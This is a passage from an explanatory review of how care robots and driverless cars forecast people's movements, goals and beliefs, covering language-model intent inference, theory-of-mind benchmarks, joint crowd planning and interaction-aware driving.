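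Knowing that a person is about to move may be enough for a one-second forecast, even if the robot can't tell where she is going. Suppose the resident has two possible destinations, 30° apart as seen from the counter, and speeds up steadily to 1.6 m/s over the first second, then holds that speed. Her possible positions are 0.4 m apart after one second and 2.9 m apart after four. The care robot needs 0.4 seconds to react and stop from 1 m/s, so it can benefit from the one-second forecast.

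The program has no data on where the glasses are, so it avoids the mistake of favouring the window. It can spread probability across several directions until she starts to turn.

As with inverse planning, knowing the resident's beliefs would help most before she moves, but her beliefs about the robot can also matter within the final second. A resident who has noticed the robot may stop mid-step, while one who hasn't will keep going, and the two may look much the same until one slows. Gaze could help tell them apart. *EgoTraj* (2026), a separate dataset from *EgoTraj-Bench*, records where walkers look as well as where they go, to measure how much gaze improves forecasts. It captures gaze from the walker's own viewpoint, but a care robot behind the resident may see only the back of her head.

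## Language and vision models as judges of what people intend

Programs that forecast paths have no data on where a resident left her glasses, but a robot can send a description of the situation to a large language model and use it to predict where she will look. These models are trained on large amounts of text, including many stories of people looking for things where they left them. If the description includes the resident leaving her glasses on the kitchen table and a carer moving them while she was out of the room, the model can predict that she will look on the table. A vision-language model also accepts images, so the robot can include pictures of the kitchen.

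### From a scene to a plan

The robot's software assembles a prompt, the text and images given to the model. It might list where each object is, who moved it and when the resident was in the room. The model returns a likely goal or belief, preferably in a fixed format such as "wants: glasses; expects them: on the table". A planner then converts this output into positions and times, and chooses a route that keeps clear of the table.

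*Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compares 19 methods of this general kind and divides them into two groups. Prompting methods ask a language model directly about the person and rely on what it learned in training. Model-based methods keep an explicit record of the person's possible beliefs and goals and calculate from that, so it is easier to see how they reached an answer. The review also describes combinations in which a language model generates a proposal and a rule-based program checks it.

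Language models could help with the missing-goal problem in inverse planning. An engineer might forget to list the door as a possible destination, but a language model may suggest it when asked where someone at the counter could be going. The model may also leave the door out, and the planner could not detect the omission.

### A building task with hidden goals

Mangalindan, Gokhale and colleagues (2026), in *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human–Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals*, combined a language model with explicit probabilities. A person and a robot sit on opposite sides of a grid measuring four cells in each direction, and take turns to place nine coloured pieces. Each has a picture of how the finished structure should look from their own side, and neither can see the other's picture. The robot infers the person's picture as follows:

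1. The program lists the pictures the person might have. The experiment used four, each with a starting probability of 25%.
2. For each picture, the language model predicts what a person trying to build it would do.
3. The model compares these predictions with the person's actual moves and scores how well each picture fits.
4. The program treats the scores as likelihoods and updates the probabilities with Bayes' rule.
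5. The model chooses the next stage of the structure to work on, then a particular piece and position.
6. A rule-based checker rejects the move if the piece is unavailable, overlaps another piece, extends outside the grid or has nothing underneath it. The model receives the reason and tries again.

Suppose the scores are 0.6 for one picture, 0.2 for another and 0.1 for each of the other two. The probability of the best-fitting picture then rises from 25% to 60%, and to 86% if the next update produces the same scores. In ordinary inverse planning, these likelihoods come from a formula and a planner that works out good moves for every goal. Using a language model avoids that computation, but its scores don't measure how often people make each move. If they are too extreme, the robot will be overconfident. Mangalindan and colleagues list calibrated uncertainty as future work.

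Five graduate students each worked with three versions of the robot. One had the full system, and another had the same language model without the estimate of the person's picture. The third was trained with a simulated partner through reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error.

| Version | Average steps | Students who finished | Average trust score afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
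| Language model with goal inference | 5.2 | 5 of 5 | 84.9 |
| Language model without goal inference | 6.4 | 5 of 5 | 81.1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 10.2 | 1 of 5 | 57.1 |

The average trust score before the experiment was 68.6. Four students gave up on the reinforcement-learning robot in frustration, so its 10.2 steps come mostly from unfinished attempts. With only five people, the difference of 1.2 steps between the two language-model versions could easily be due to chance. The average probability of the correct picture rose after each update, which is more direct evidence that the inference worked.

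Simulations gave a very different ranking. Two reinforcement-learning programs working together finished all ten tasks, in five steps on average. Two language-model planners finished only six of ten within the 15-step limit. The reinforcement-learning program had evidently learned to work with a partner like itself, so working with people was a distribution shift. The language-model planner did better with people than with another planner, perhaps because the people also adjusted to it.

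The checker makes sure that a piece will fit, but it doesn't check whether someone's hand is in the way. The person and the robot took turns, which kept them from reaching for the same place at once. In a kitchen, the robot would need a separate system to stop it when a person reaches for the same place.

### Knowing what a person can see

To predict what the resident believes, a model has to account for what she could and could not see. Verma, Bhambri and Kambhampati tested this with GPT-4, one of the strongest language models of its time, in *Theory of Mind abilities of Large Language Models in Human-Robot Interaction* (2024). They wrote 20 descriptions of a person watching a robot and asked how the person would interpret its behaviour. In one, the robot picks up a block and steps to the left, showing which of two places it is going to. This tests second-order theory of mind, because the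 model has to judge what a person would believe about the robot's goal. GPT-4's answers largely matched those of 100 human participants.

The researchers then added a sentence to each description saying that the person could not see the robot. This made "Can't say" the correct answer, so they added it to the options. GPT-4 chose it in only one of the 20 cases. It also did worse when the description mentioned a label on the robot that the person could not read, although the label did not change the correct answer.

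People did much better with the same changes. When 20 new participants watched a video with the robot blurred out, 75% correctly chose "Can't say". A version of GPT-4 that accepted images responded that it could not see the robot but still answered the question incorrectly.

Researchers have used the Director Task, a test from psychology, to find a similar gap in models much newer than GPT-4. A "director" faces the participant across a table with blocks on it, and a partition hides one block from the director. If the hidden block is the largest and the director asks for the largest block, the participant should choose the largest one the director can see.

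*Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested nine leading models on 12 scenes of this kind. On average, the models correctly identified which blocks the director could see 71.3% of the time, but chose the right block to move only 12.0% of the time. Seven models never chose correctly, while Gemini 3.0 Pro always did. The researchers retested seven of the models with nothing hidden from the director, and each chose correctly at least 11 times out of 12, so these models could see the blocks and understand the instruction. Adults also find it harder to act on the director's view than to report it. In earlier studies, the gap between the two tasks was about 44 percentage points for adults, compared with 59 for the models.

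Making the nine models state what the director could see before they chose raised their accuracy on the choice from 12.0% to 59.3%. But Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, found that this step can also lower accuracy. They showed newer models 160 scenes, five times each. Six of OpenAI's GPT models chose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often when first asked about the director's view, though they still mostly reported that view correctly.

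Guo and colleagues think the extra question changes how the models interpret the request. After a question about the director's view, "Which number will you move?" can look like a question about the model's own view. The written reasoning of another model, Qwen3.8-27B, fits this explanation. With the extra question, the share of its reasoning in which it looked for the largest block in its own view rose from 12% to 39%.

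When Guo and colleagues added a sentence stating that the director did not know about the hidden block and was referring only to visible ones, the share of replies that correctly reported the director's view but still chose the hidden block fell below 1%. The six GPT models still chose the right block only 53% to 96% of the time, often because they picked the visible block with the highest number painted on it.

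The strongest model in the study, GPT-6 Astra, hardly needed the help. It chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies, even with the extra question. If every encounter were as simple as a few numbered cubes on a table, a robot with 1,000 close encounters a day would make this mistake two or three times daily at that rate.

These results make it hard to give general advice about prompts. Telling a robot's model to work out what the resident can see before predicting her next move might improve the prediction or ruin it. Engineers need to test the exact wording on the exact model they will use, and retest it whenever the supplier updates the model.

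### Reading movement and gaze

Unlike the speaker in the Director Task, a resident who turns from the counter usually doesn't say what she wants, so the robot has to judge her intention from how she moves.

Zhang, Sun and colleagues also tested their nine models on animations of two triangles. In some, one triangle appears to coax or mock the other, and most people describe the triangles as if they had intentions. The models received each animation as a grid of 16 still frames and described what was happening. Their descriptions scored 2.31 out of 5 for how much intention they attributed to the triangles, compared with 4.3 for typical adults in an earlier study. The comparison is only approximate because AI judges scored the models' descriptions, while human judges scored the adults'.

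When the researchers gave four of the models the frames in reverse order, the average scores barely changed, so the models apparently made little use of the order of events. This may matter more for robots than the previous result, because the order of events distinguishes a person approaching a robot from one backing away.

In *MindPower*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) created 590 scenes in simulated homes to test whether models could infer what people needed and plan how to help. In one, Alice puts an apple on the table and leaves, and David moves it to the refrigerator. When Alice comes back and walks around, the robot should conclude that she is looking for the apple in the wrong place, then fetch it for her.

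The researchers scored each plan by how many of the actions in a reference answer it contained. GPT-4o scored 2.91% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.54%, while a smaller model that the researchers trained on similar scenes reached 15.40%. People scored only 26.26%, probably because there is often more than one sensible way to help and the scoring counts only one. A plan could therefore score low and still be useful, but people did about nine times as well as GPT-4o. Newer models have since replaced both commercial models.

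The models' mistakes came from relying on the surroundings and giving too little weight to the person's movements, which could be dangerous near a moving robot. In a kitchen scene, a model might predict that someone would clean the dishes when she was searching for an object that another person had taken. When a man in a wheelchair tried to reach a distant cup, GPT-4o predicted that he meant to open the refrigerator. Predictions based on the surroundings will often be right, because people in kitchens usually do kitchen tasks, but they fail when someone does something unexpected.

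*Belief Without Behavior* (Yan, Sergeant-Perthuis and Rudrauf, 2026) describes MOSAIC, a test that comes closer to what a robot must do because agents must read each other's movement, gaze and facial expressions. Two simulated agents share a room with two boxes, one of which contains money. One agent knows which box it is and has to help or mislead the other. They take turns acting for ten rounds and speak in every third round. After the last round, the box nearest the agent who doesn't know opens.

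Yan and colleagues tested 11 vision-language models in 200 trials each. Most could not produce consistent signals with their movement and gaze, and telling them to consider the other agent's beliefs did not reliably change their behaviour in the expected way. Several tended to end up at the same box whatever the other agent did. The clearest signals came from a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). When its goal was to help, it consistently moved and looked towards the correct box, but the other agent's final choice was almost unrelated to these signals.

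Images did little to help the two models that the researchers examined more closely. One behaved much the same with a blank picture as with a view of the room. When cooperating, the other gave clearer signals without a picture. The task was possible, since a program with a separate component built to track beliefs succeeded at it.

MOSAIC tested only open models of up to 15 billion parameters, so it doesn't show how the strongest commercial models would perform. It also didn't test people for comparison. Its results are still relevant to robots because small models are the easiest to run on a robot's own computer, without a network connection that may be slow or fail.

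### Right once and right every time

A robot has to make these judgements all day, so one correct answer is not enough. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, measured how consistently models answer 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four closely related versions. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. When models had to answer correctly across repeated tries and related versions, the average fell to 85.8%. The best result was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, attributes to GPT-6.2 Astra.

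Suppose a robot queries a model once a second and each answer has a 97% chance of being right. If the errors are independent, the chance of a minute without a mistake is 0.97⁶⁰, or 16%. In practice, the errors would probably cluster, because consecutive images look alike. The robot would then have more minutes without a mistake, but also longer runs of wrong answers.

Mistakes in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in the exam, and giving models more time to reason helped far less with these questions than with text. This is a serious limitation for a robot, which has to work out which way the resident is facing before it can infer what she has seen. If the model misreads the picture, further reasoning starts from a false premise. Engineers can reduce the problem by using separate detectors to identify people, head directions and objects, then giving the results to the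 model as text. The detectors also make mistakes, but engineers can measure those separately.

The exam overstates how often models fail at easy questions in general, because its designers started from questions that at least one model had got wrong. Given several tries, the five best models could solve every group of questions, so they failed more from inconsistency than from inability. A robot could ask a model the same question several times in parallel and treat disagreement among the answers as a sign of uncertainty, although agreement would not prove that the answer was right.

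### How far a person walks while a model answers

A model's response time is roughly

t = t_network + t_input + n / r,

where t_network is the time needed to send the prompt and receive the reply, t_input is the time the model takes to process the prompt, n is the number of tokens it writes and r is how many it writes per second. A token is a word or part of a word, and any written reasoning before the answer counts towards n.

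The next table assumes 0.1 seconds for the network, 0.4 seconds for the input and 100 tokens per second. These figures are illustrative, and real times vary widely with the model and the computer. The last column shows the protective separation distance between a person walking at 1.6 m/s and the care robot travelling at 1 m/s, if the robot waited for the answer before reacting.

| Reply | Response time | Distance the person walks | Gap the robot would need |
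|---|---|---|---|
| No model, stopping system only | None | None | 1.09 m |
| 5 tokens, such as "towards the table" | 0.55 s | 0.88 m | 2.52 m |
| 50 tokens, a short explanation | 1.0 s | 1.6 m | 3.69 m |
| 500 tokens, with reasoning | 5.5 s | 8.8 m | 15.39 m |

Each second of waiting adds 2.6 m to the gap the robot must keep from a person, because the two may be moving towards each other. Most kitchens are too small for a robot that needs a 15 m gap.

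Systems that call a model several times are slower still. The building-task robot updates its estimate and chooses a move in four steps: it predicts the person's actions, compares these predictions with what she did, chooses a subgoal and chooses a piece. At one second per call, these steps would take four seconds, during which a person could walk 6.4 m. Mangalindan and colleagues chose a small model, GPT-5.4 nano, partly to limit such delays, and their task allowed each player to wait for the other.

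Faster computers will shorten these times. Running a small model on the robot could also avoid the network delay, but the models in MOSAIC were that small and were poor at interpreting movement. Asking for a shorter answer saves time too, but the answer may then leave out reasoning that the model needs.

### Questions worth asking early

Language and vision models are better suited to predictions that a robot can start well before it needs them. Suppose the carer moves the glasses five minutes before the resident returns. Even a model that takes 30 seconds can predict in time that the resident will probably look on the table. When she returns, the robot can use this prediction as the starting probability for a faster program that tracks her movements and updates the forecast many times a second.

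The same models could suggest what people might be trying to do when a robot enters an unfamiliar room, or work out from a conversation that someone is about to leave. They could also recommend a lower speed near a person who seems unsteady, or prompt the robot to ask "Are you looking for your glasses?" when someone's behaviour is hard to interpret. In each case the robot has at least several seconds to decide, and a person can often correct a mistake.

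Language and vision models are unsuitable for deciding whether someone will step in front of the robot within the next half second. Their answers also should not reduce the 1.09 m gap that the stopping system enforces.

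## Predicting people who react to the robot

People often change course when a robot approaches, but most forecasting programs don't account for this. They use the past movements of the resident in the nursing home kitchen to predict where she will walk, and the care robot then plans a route around the forecast. The forecast leaves out the robot's next move, even though that may be the main reason she stops, speeds up or steps aside.

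### Why robots freeze in crowds

Trautman and Krause (2010), in *Unfreezing the robot*, described the freezing robot problem. When a robot that plans in this way enters a crowd and its surroundings become complex enough, the planner treats every route forward as unsafe. The robot then stops or makes needless detours, although there is usually a way through.

Vague forecasts are one cause. Suppose the robot can locate a person to within 0.1 m and may misjudge her velocity by up to 0.3 m/s in any direction. Its forecast of her position could be wrong by 0.4 m after one second and by 1.3 m after four. If the robot is 0.6 m wide and each person is 0.5 m wide, the robot's centre must stay at least 0.55 m from each person's centre. Two people standing 3 m apart then leave the robot's centre a gap of 1.1 m after one second. After four seconds, the two areas that its centre must avoid have merged,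 leaving no gap.

More precise forecasts help only up to a point. *Robot Navigation in Dense Crowds* (Trautman, 2013) shows that a robot can freeze even if it knows exactly which path each person is set to follow. For example, a robot 0.6 m wide cannot pass between two people who are walking towards it side by side, 0.5 m apart. It would fit if each of them moved outwards by 15 cm, as people routinely do for each other. A planner that treats their paths as fixed does not account for this, so it sends the robot all the way round them.

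Excessive caution can cause a collision. In one of Trautman's cafeteria test runs, a robot that planned as if no one would make room for it swerved so far that it hit a wall, while the people around it were passing between one another.

*Frozone* (2020) addresses freezing without assuming that people will cooperate, but is meant for moderate crowds of up to one person per square metre. In denser crowds, it is hard to keep a robot from ever freezing unless people make room.

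### Planning for everyone at once

Trautman and Krause's remedy was to forecast the robot and the people together. Trautman, Ma and colleagues, in *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds*, give the formula, which in simplified form is

P(all paths) ∝ ψ × P(robot's path) × P(first person's path) × … × P(last person's path).

Without ψ, this would just combine separate forecasts. The extra term is a product over every pair of travellers and every moment:

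ψ = Π [1 − α × exp(−d / 2h²)],

where d is the distance between the two, h sets the safety margin and α sets how strongly the model enforces it. ψ is close to one if everyone stays well apart and much smaller if any two come too close. The robot finds the likeliest combination of paths, takes the first step of its own path and then recalculates.

The next table applies the idea to a robot and a person meeting in a corridor. Considered separately, each has an 80% chance of going straight and a 20% chance of stepping aside. For simplicity, ψ is 0.01 if both go straight and 1 otherwise.

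| Robot | Person | Separate forecasts | Joint forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | Straight on | 64% | 1.7% |
| Straight on | Steps aside | 16% | 43.7% |
| Steps aside | Straight on | 16% | 43.7% |
| Steps aside | Steps aside | 4% | 10.9% |

The robot no longer freezes, because somebody gives way in nearly every likely future. But if it goes straight on, the predicted chance that the person will step aside is now 96%, up from 20%. This increase comes entirely from the assumption that people avoid collisions, not from new information about her. If she is looking at her phone, the true chance may still be 20%.

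Trautman and colleagues tested joint planning in a university cafeteria at lunchtime, in 488 runs over about three months. A wheeled robot had to travel 6 m through unscripted customers, between a buffet, a pizza counter and a soda fountain. The best version of the joint planner also modelled which of these places people might be heading for. A planner that did not allow for cooperation behaved unsafely more than three times as often. In crowds of nearly one person per square metre, the joint planner did about as well as people steering the robot by remote control.

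This is good evidence that expecting cooperation can make a robot safer as well as faster, but the conditions favoured cooperation. An operator had to stay within a few metres of the robot in case it needed to be stopped in an emergency, and Trautman and colleagues acknowledge that this probably influenced the crowd. Some customers may have made room for the operator. The operator was there for every planner, so the comparison between planners is more reliable than the absolute results.

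The robot's appearance also mattered. Customers could hardly see the first version, a camera and a laptop on a wheeled base, once the crowd exceeded 0.3 people per square metre. The researchers therefore built it up to the size of a human torso and gave it a tablet for a face and a sun hat, so that people would notice it and could make room.

### Planning around one person's response

Another remedy is to predict how a person would respond to each move the robot could make. Sadigh, Sastry and colleagues (2016), in *Planning for Autonomous Cars that Leverage Effects on Human Actions*, did this for a driverless car sharing the road with a human driver. The calculation has two stages:

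u_H*(u_R) = the u_H that maximises R_H(x, u_R, u_H)

u_R* = the u_R that maximises R_R(x, u_R, u_H*(u_R)).

The variable x describes the positions and motion of both cars, u_R and u_H are the actions of the driverless car and the human driver, and R_R and R_H score the results for each of them. The first line gives the driver's predicted best response to each action the car might take. The second gives the best action for the car, taking her response into account. *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* calls this a leader–follower game, with the car as leader. The researchers obtained R_H by inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates what people value from how they behave.

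The car generated manoeuvres that nobody had programmed. It merged in front of a driver to make her slow down, and blocked two lanes to send her into a third. At a crossroads it backed up slightly so that she would go first. A user study suggested that the car could change what drivers did.

Designers can choose how selfishly a car drives. In *Collaborative Planning for Mixed-Autonomy Lane Merging*, Bansal, Cosgun and colleagues (2018) gave their simulated car a "selfishness factor" that set how much weight it put on the other driver's interests. They tested six values with 21 people and found that the value affected how quickly both cars could merge.

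The main benefits of this approach are efficiency and clearer communication. *Planning for cars that coordinate with people*, a later version of Sadigh and colleagues' work, describes the older method, which treats other cars as moving obstacles, as "physically safe" but defensive and hard for others to interpret. Relying on a driver's response gives up some of that safety. Suppose a driverless car travelling at 25 m/s merges 15 m ahead of a driver travelling at 30 m/s. If the driver starts braking after one second, at 3 m/s², she slows to the car's speed with almost 6 m left between them. If she is reading a message and doesn't look up for three seconds, she hits the car before she can brake.

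Newer planners consider more than one possible response. *Active Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Path Integral via Ego-Conditioned Generative Predictions* (Mustafa, Bouzidi and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that generates a range of reactions to each action the car is considering, then averages the penalty score and collision risk over that range. The planner can also choose actions that reveal what another driver is going to do. In closed-loop simulations, a car using it was safer and more efficient than one that made its forecasts before planning. Most forecasting models still leave out the car's planned move, according to *INTERACT* (2026), which adapts an existing model to include it without retraining.

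Forecasts of this kind can be misleading if they come from recordings of human drivers. Suppose 70% of drivers would slow down for a merging car. People can often tell who these drivers are, so they merge in front of 80% of them and only 5% of the rest. In the recordings, the other driver then slows down in 97% of merges. If a driverless car merged without picking up the cues people use, only 70% of drivers would slow down.

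Engineers can search recordings for some of the dangerous exceptions. *Identifying Driver Interactions via Conditional Behavior Prediction* (2021) describes a score based on how much one driver's planned move changes the forecast for another. Among other uses, the score can be used to find potentially unsafe encounters in which a driver's expectations were wrong.

### When people do not make room

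Santjoko, Cinun and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When to Adapt*, measured what happens when a robot relies on people to cooperate and they don't. Their simulated robot crossed a 12 m by 12 m space among 20 simulated pedestrians. They trained one version among pedestrians who ignored the robot, which made it cautious, and another among pedestrians who avoided it. A third, adaptive version started from the cautious program and relied on cooperation only as far as the people nearby seemed to be reacting to the robot. Each figure below comes from 1,250 runs, and the route lengths cover successful runs only.

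| Version | Collisions, people avoid robot | Route, people avoid robot | Collisions, people ignore robot | Route, people ignore robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 0% | 16.2 m | 2.8% | 16.5 m |
| Expects cooperation | 0.8% | 10.7 m | 40.5% | 11.6 m |
| Adaptive | 0.7% | 11.0 m | 4.5% | 15.8 m |

The version that expected cooperation took much shorter routes and was almost as safe as the cautious one, as long as people made room. When they didn't, it collided in two runs out of five. Testing it only among cooperative people would not have revealed this risk.

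The adaptive version avoided most of these collisions, but it was still less safe than the cautious one. The researchers also tested three kinds of crowd in which only some people reacted. Averaged over all five conditions, the adaptive robot took routes 17% shorter than the cautious robot's, but it collided in 4.0% of runs, compared with 1.6% for the cautious robot. That may be a reasonable trade for a small, soft robot moving slowly, but it would be a poor one for a robot carrying hot tea.

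In a test with a real wheeled robot and virtual pedestrians, the adaptive version succeeded in all 30 trials, while the version that expected cooperation succeeded in 23. However, the researchers told the robot in advance which pedestrians would react, so this didn't test whether it could infer that. Even with 30 successes in 30 trials, the true failure rate could be nearly 10%.

### What the other driver expects

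How a driver responds to a merging car depends partly on whether she expects it to merge. Suppose she has a 95% chance of braking in time if she expects the merge, and a 40% chance if she thinks the car will stay in its lane. If there is a 30% chance that she expects the merge, her overall chance of braking in time is 0.3 × 0.95 + 0.7 × 0.4, or about 57%. If indicating for a few seconds first raises the chance that she expects the merge from 30% to 90%, her overall chance of braking in time rises to about 90%. A car with a second-order theory of mind could make this calculation and delay merging until she was likely to be ready.

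To predict how people will react to it, a car needs a realistic model of how people predict cars. Parekh, Bramblett and colleagues argue in *Using High-Level Patterns to Estimate How Humans Predict a Robot will Behave* that earlier methods treat people too much like robots by assuming that people forecast every small change in steering and speed. They propose that people recognise a general pattern, such as "merging" or "staying in lane", and make rough predictions from it.

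Their program compresses the recent movements of both cars into one of a small number of codes. Three channels with two possible values each, for example, give only eight codes, so the program has to group similar journeys together. A second part converts the code and the cars' current positions into the movements a person would expect next. The researchers trained the program on 2,000 simulated journeys for each of two settings, a motorway and an area with obstacles. On the motorway, the codes came to represent merging left, merging right and going straight on, although nobody had labelled these patterns.

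They then tested the program online with 22 people, who each completed ten trials per setting. In each trial, participants watched four complete encounters and the beginning of a fifth, then predicted the robot's next three moves from several starting points. They measured the angle between the program's predicted directions and the participants' answers on a scale from 0 (same direction) to 2 (opposite direction). In both settings, the new program's predictions matched people's significantly better than those of a standard program that could use a continuous range of codes.

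The study supports the idea that people predict robots in broad patterns, although the program did not match people's predictions perfectly. For one code, it predicted that people would expect the robot to head for the bottom-right goal, but they sometimes chose the bottom-left. The participants also watched from outside and had time to think, so someone driving beside the car might expect something different. The study did not test whether a car that used these estimates would have fewer accidents.

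A robot can also try to change what people expect it to do. In *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, the robot uses the second-order estimate to choose actions that will lead an observer to infer its real goal. *Informative Communication of Robot Plans* (2025) applies a similar idea to speech. Its robot compares its own beliefs and plans with an estimate of what the user thinks they are, and says whatever will best reduce the difference. The method assumes the user knows exactly how the robot works, but few nursing home residents will know this.

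In the card-sorting study by Callaghan and colleagues, people chose more informative cards and rated the feedback as more useful when the learner modelled their expectations. But their sessions were not significantly shorter, and they were no more confident that the learner was learning. Many could not tell the different versions of the learner apart. Callaghan and colleagues suggest that the task was too simple to show the full benefit, which a harder task could test.

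### People who have not noticed the danger

All these methods work best with people who are paying attention. Hosseinzadeh, Sinopoli and Bobick (2023), in *Toward Safe and Efficient Human–Robot Interaction via Behavior-Driven Danger Signaling*, introduced the danger awareness coefficient to represent those who are not. In their model, a person chooses the action with the lowest cost:

cost = distance from her goal + effort + A × danger from the robot.

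The coefficient A is 1 for a "concerned" person, who keeps away from the robot, and 0 for an "unconcerned" person, who acts as if it were not there. An unconcerned person may not have seen the robot, may not recognise the danger (a young child, for example), or may assume it is the robot's job to keep clear.

The robot estimates whether a person is concerned or unconcerned by comparing her movements with what each type would do. The planner in *Safe and Efficient Robot Action Planning in the Presence of Unconcerned Humans* assumes that half of a person's actions are deliberate and half are chosen at random from 25 options. The action that the model predicts therefore has a probability of 0.5 + 0.5/25, or 52%, and every other action has a probability of 2%. Suppose a concerned person would step aside and an unconcerned one would walk straight on. If the robot starts with even odds and sees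 the person walk straight on once, its probability that she is unconcerned rises to 96%.

Because it updates twice a second, the robot can quickly become cautious around someone who ignores it, but it can become overconfident just as quickly. If a person who hasn't seen the robot steps round a chair, and the model happens to predict that move for a concerned person, the robot will calculate a 96% probability that she is keeping out of its way.

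In a test, a person walked towards a small robot that moved at up to 0.3 m/s. The robot deviated 62% more from its ideal route when the person was unconcerned than when she was concerned. This behaviour is desirable, but the planner assumes that the robot already knows where the person is going and how she weighs speed against safety.

Santjoko and colleagues trained a program to recognise who is reacting to the robot without needing to know people's goals. In simulation, it was right 85% of the time on average, compared with 72% for a version of the danger-awareness method. Errors could hurt someone when the robot wrongly expects a person to react, which happened 12.6% of the time in crowds where nobody reacted. On recordings of real people near a moving robot, the program's accuracy fell to 73%, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers suggest adding body orientation and gaze, which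 could help distinguish a person who has decided not to move from one who hasn't looked up.

A robot can also try to get a person's attention. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues had a simulated car warn pedestrians when the risk of a collision began to restrict its plans. They tested it on 1,000 simulated pedestrians. Half were concerned, a quarter were unconcerned, and a quarter became concerned when warned. With warnings, the car slowed down about 90% less often and made about 70% fewer full stops.

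Those figures depend on the share of people who respond to a warning, and the researchers chose that share themselves. In a nursing home, some residents may not hear the warning, and others may stop to find out where the noise is coming from. But the warning is also a useful test, because if a resident doesn't respond, for whatever reason, the robot should assume that she will keep walking.

### How a robot makes its own data out of date

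People may also ignore a robot because they have learned to trust it. Hosseinzadeh and colleagues explain this with a theory that people differ in how many steps ahead they reason about each other. Someone who doesn't think about the robot walks straight on. Someone who expects the robot to ignore her keeps out of its way. Someone who expects the robot to avoid her can also walk straight on, relying on it to stop. A robot that watched only her path could not distinguish her from someone who hadn't seen it.

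People's reactions to the robot can create a feedback loop. Suppose 5% of residents walk in front of a care robot in its first month, and engineers set its safety margins to match. The robot always stops, so residents learn that they don't need to wait. Six months later, 15% walk in front of it, but it still predicts 5%. If the engineers retrain it on newer recordings, it will stop more often, which gives residents even less reason to wait.

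If the robot pushes ahead of people, residents can learn to stand back, and nearly everyone in new recordings will then give way. A robot trained on those recordings will push ahead more confidently. It will be badly prepared for a visitor who has never met it, or for a resident who usually waits but is distracted that day.

The recordings also don't show what people would have done if the robot had acted differently. When the robot stops and a resident walks past, engineers can't tell whether she would have waited if it had kept going. They could not learn this from more recordings of the robot behaving the same way.

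Santjoko and colleagues provide some direct evidence for one part of the loop. They trained a program to recognise who was reacting, let the adaptive robot use it, and then added recordings of the new situations it encountered to the training data. Accuracy rose from 77% to 85%. This suggests that the robot's new behaviour had led it into situations that the original data covered poorly, although some of the gain may have come from the extra data alone. The simulated pedestrians followed fixed rules and did not learn from experience, so the test did not include people getting used to the robot.

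A practical precaution is to record what the robot was doing each time a person responded, then recheck the forecasts whenever the robot's behaviour changes. Some statistical methods widen the safety margin as errors accumulate, but they can do so only after the errors have begun.

### Interaction instead of mind-reading

Modeling a person's attention, trust and beliefs about the robot gives the robot more hidden states to infer. Jung argues that robotics should put less effort into inferring such states and more into interaction itself. The argument draws on fields that study how people make their actions understandable to each other in conversation and everyday life.

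Jung gives the example of a person in a hallway who raises a hand and moves it from side to side. He argues that the gesture is only a potential greeting, and becomes one when the other person treats it as one. The usual view is that it expresses an intention to greet, which an observer has to infer. On Jung's account, if the care robot slows down beside the resident, this may become an invitation to go first because she takes it as one.

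Jung thinks much of robotics rests on three mistaken assumptions: that behaviour expresses hidden states, that understanding behaviour means inferring those states, and that a passive observer has all the information needed to infer them. The false-belief test has the last assumption built in, because the child watches the story without taking part. A robot in a kitchen can act as well as watch, so it can learn things it could not learn by watching alone.

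Each move would then both make progress and test how the person responds. If the robot edges forward and she steps back, they have settled who goes first without the robot representing what she believes. Jung recommends training robots to respond promptly, detect whether the person is responding to them, and repair the interaction when something unexpected happens. Jung takes large language models as evidence that a system can respond sensibly by predicting a plausible next action, without inferring mental states.

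Jung also cites Sadigh and colleagues'* car as a promising example because it learns about drivers by interacting with them. But the car chooses its moves using an estimate of what the driver values, which is a hidden state. The example therefore supports having robots act in order to learn about people, but it is weak evidence that robots don't need to infer hidden states.

The best reply to Jung is that a robot has to choose its next move before it sees how the person responds, so it needs some forecast of which moves are safe. Suppose the robot edges forward 10 cm at 0.25 m/s to test the reaction of a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s, and she takes one second to react visibly. She covers 1.6 m in that time. The robot also moves 10 cm and must keep a 0.51 m gap at this speed, so it has to start when she is at least 2.2 m away. A small kitchen may not have room for this test.

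Someone who hasn't noticed the robot, like the resident at the counter with her back turned, also can't respond to its movements. A robot trained as Jung suggests might detect that she isn't responding and wait. But it couldn't predict from her lack of response which way she would walk if she suddenly turned round. It might be able to if it knew that she believes her glasses are on the table.

The models Jung wants also make forecasts, since they predict plausible next actions, and this narrows the disagreement. Like the Human Scene Transformer, they don't represent beliefs, but that may not matter in the last second before a possible collision. The disagreement is mainly about the seconds before that, when the person and the robot still have time to influence each other.

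An experiment could compare a robot that estimates people's goals, beliefs and attention with one that learns only to coordinate and recover from misunderstandings. Both would need the same sensors, top speed and independent stopping system. Participants would include people watching the robot, people absorbed in something else, and people with a false belief about where an object was. Some should return for several weeks, to give them time to change how they behave around the robot.

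Jung's view would gain support if the second robot did at least as well in unfamiliar situations and did not improve further when given estimates of people's beliefs. The case for theory of mind would be stronger if those estimates prevented dangerous encounters with people who were not responding to the robot, especially people who had not yet begun to move. The researchers could count how often the stopping system had to intervene. Interventions would be far more common than injuries, so the researchers could detect a difference between the robots with far fewer encounters.

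## Turning uncertain predictions into safe movement

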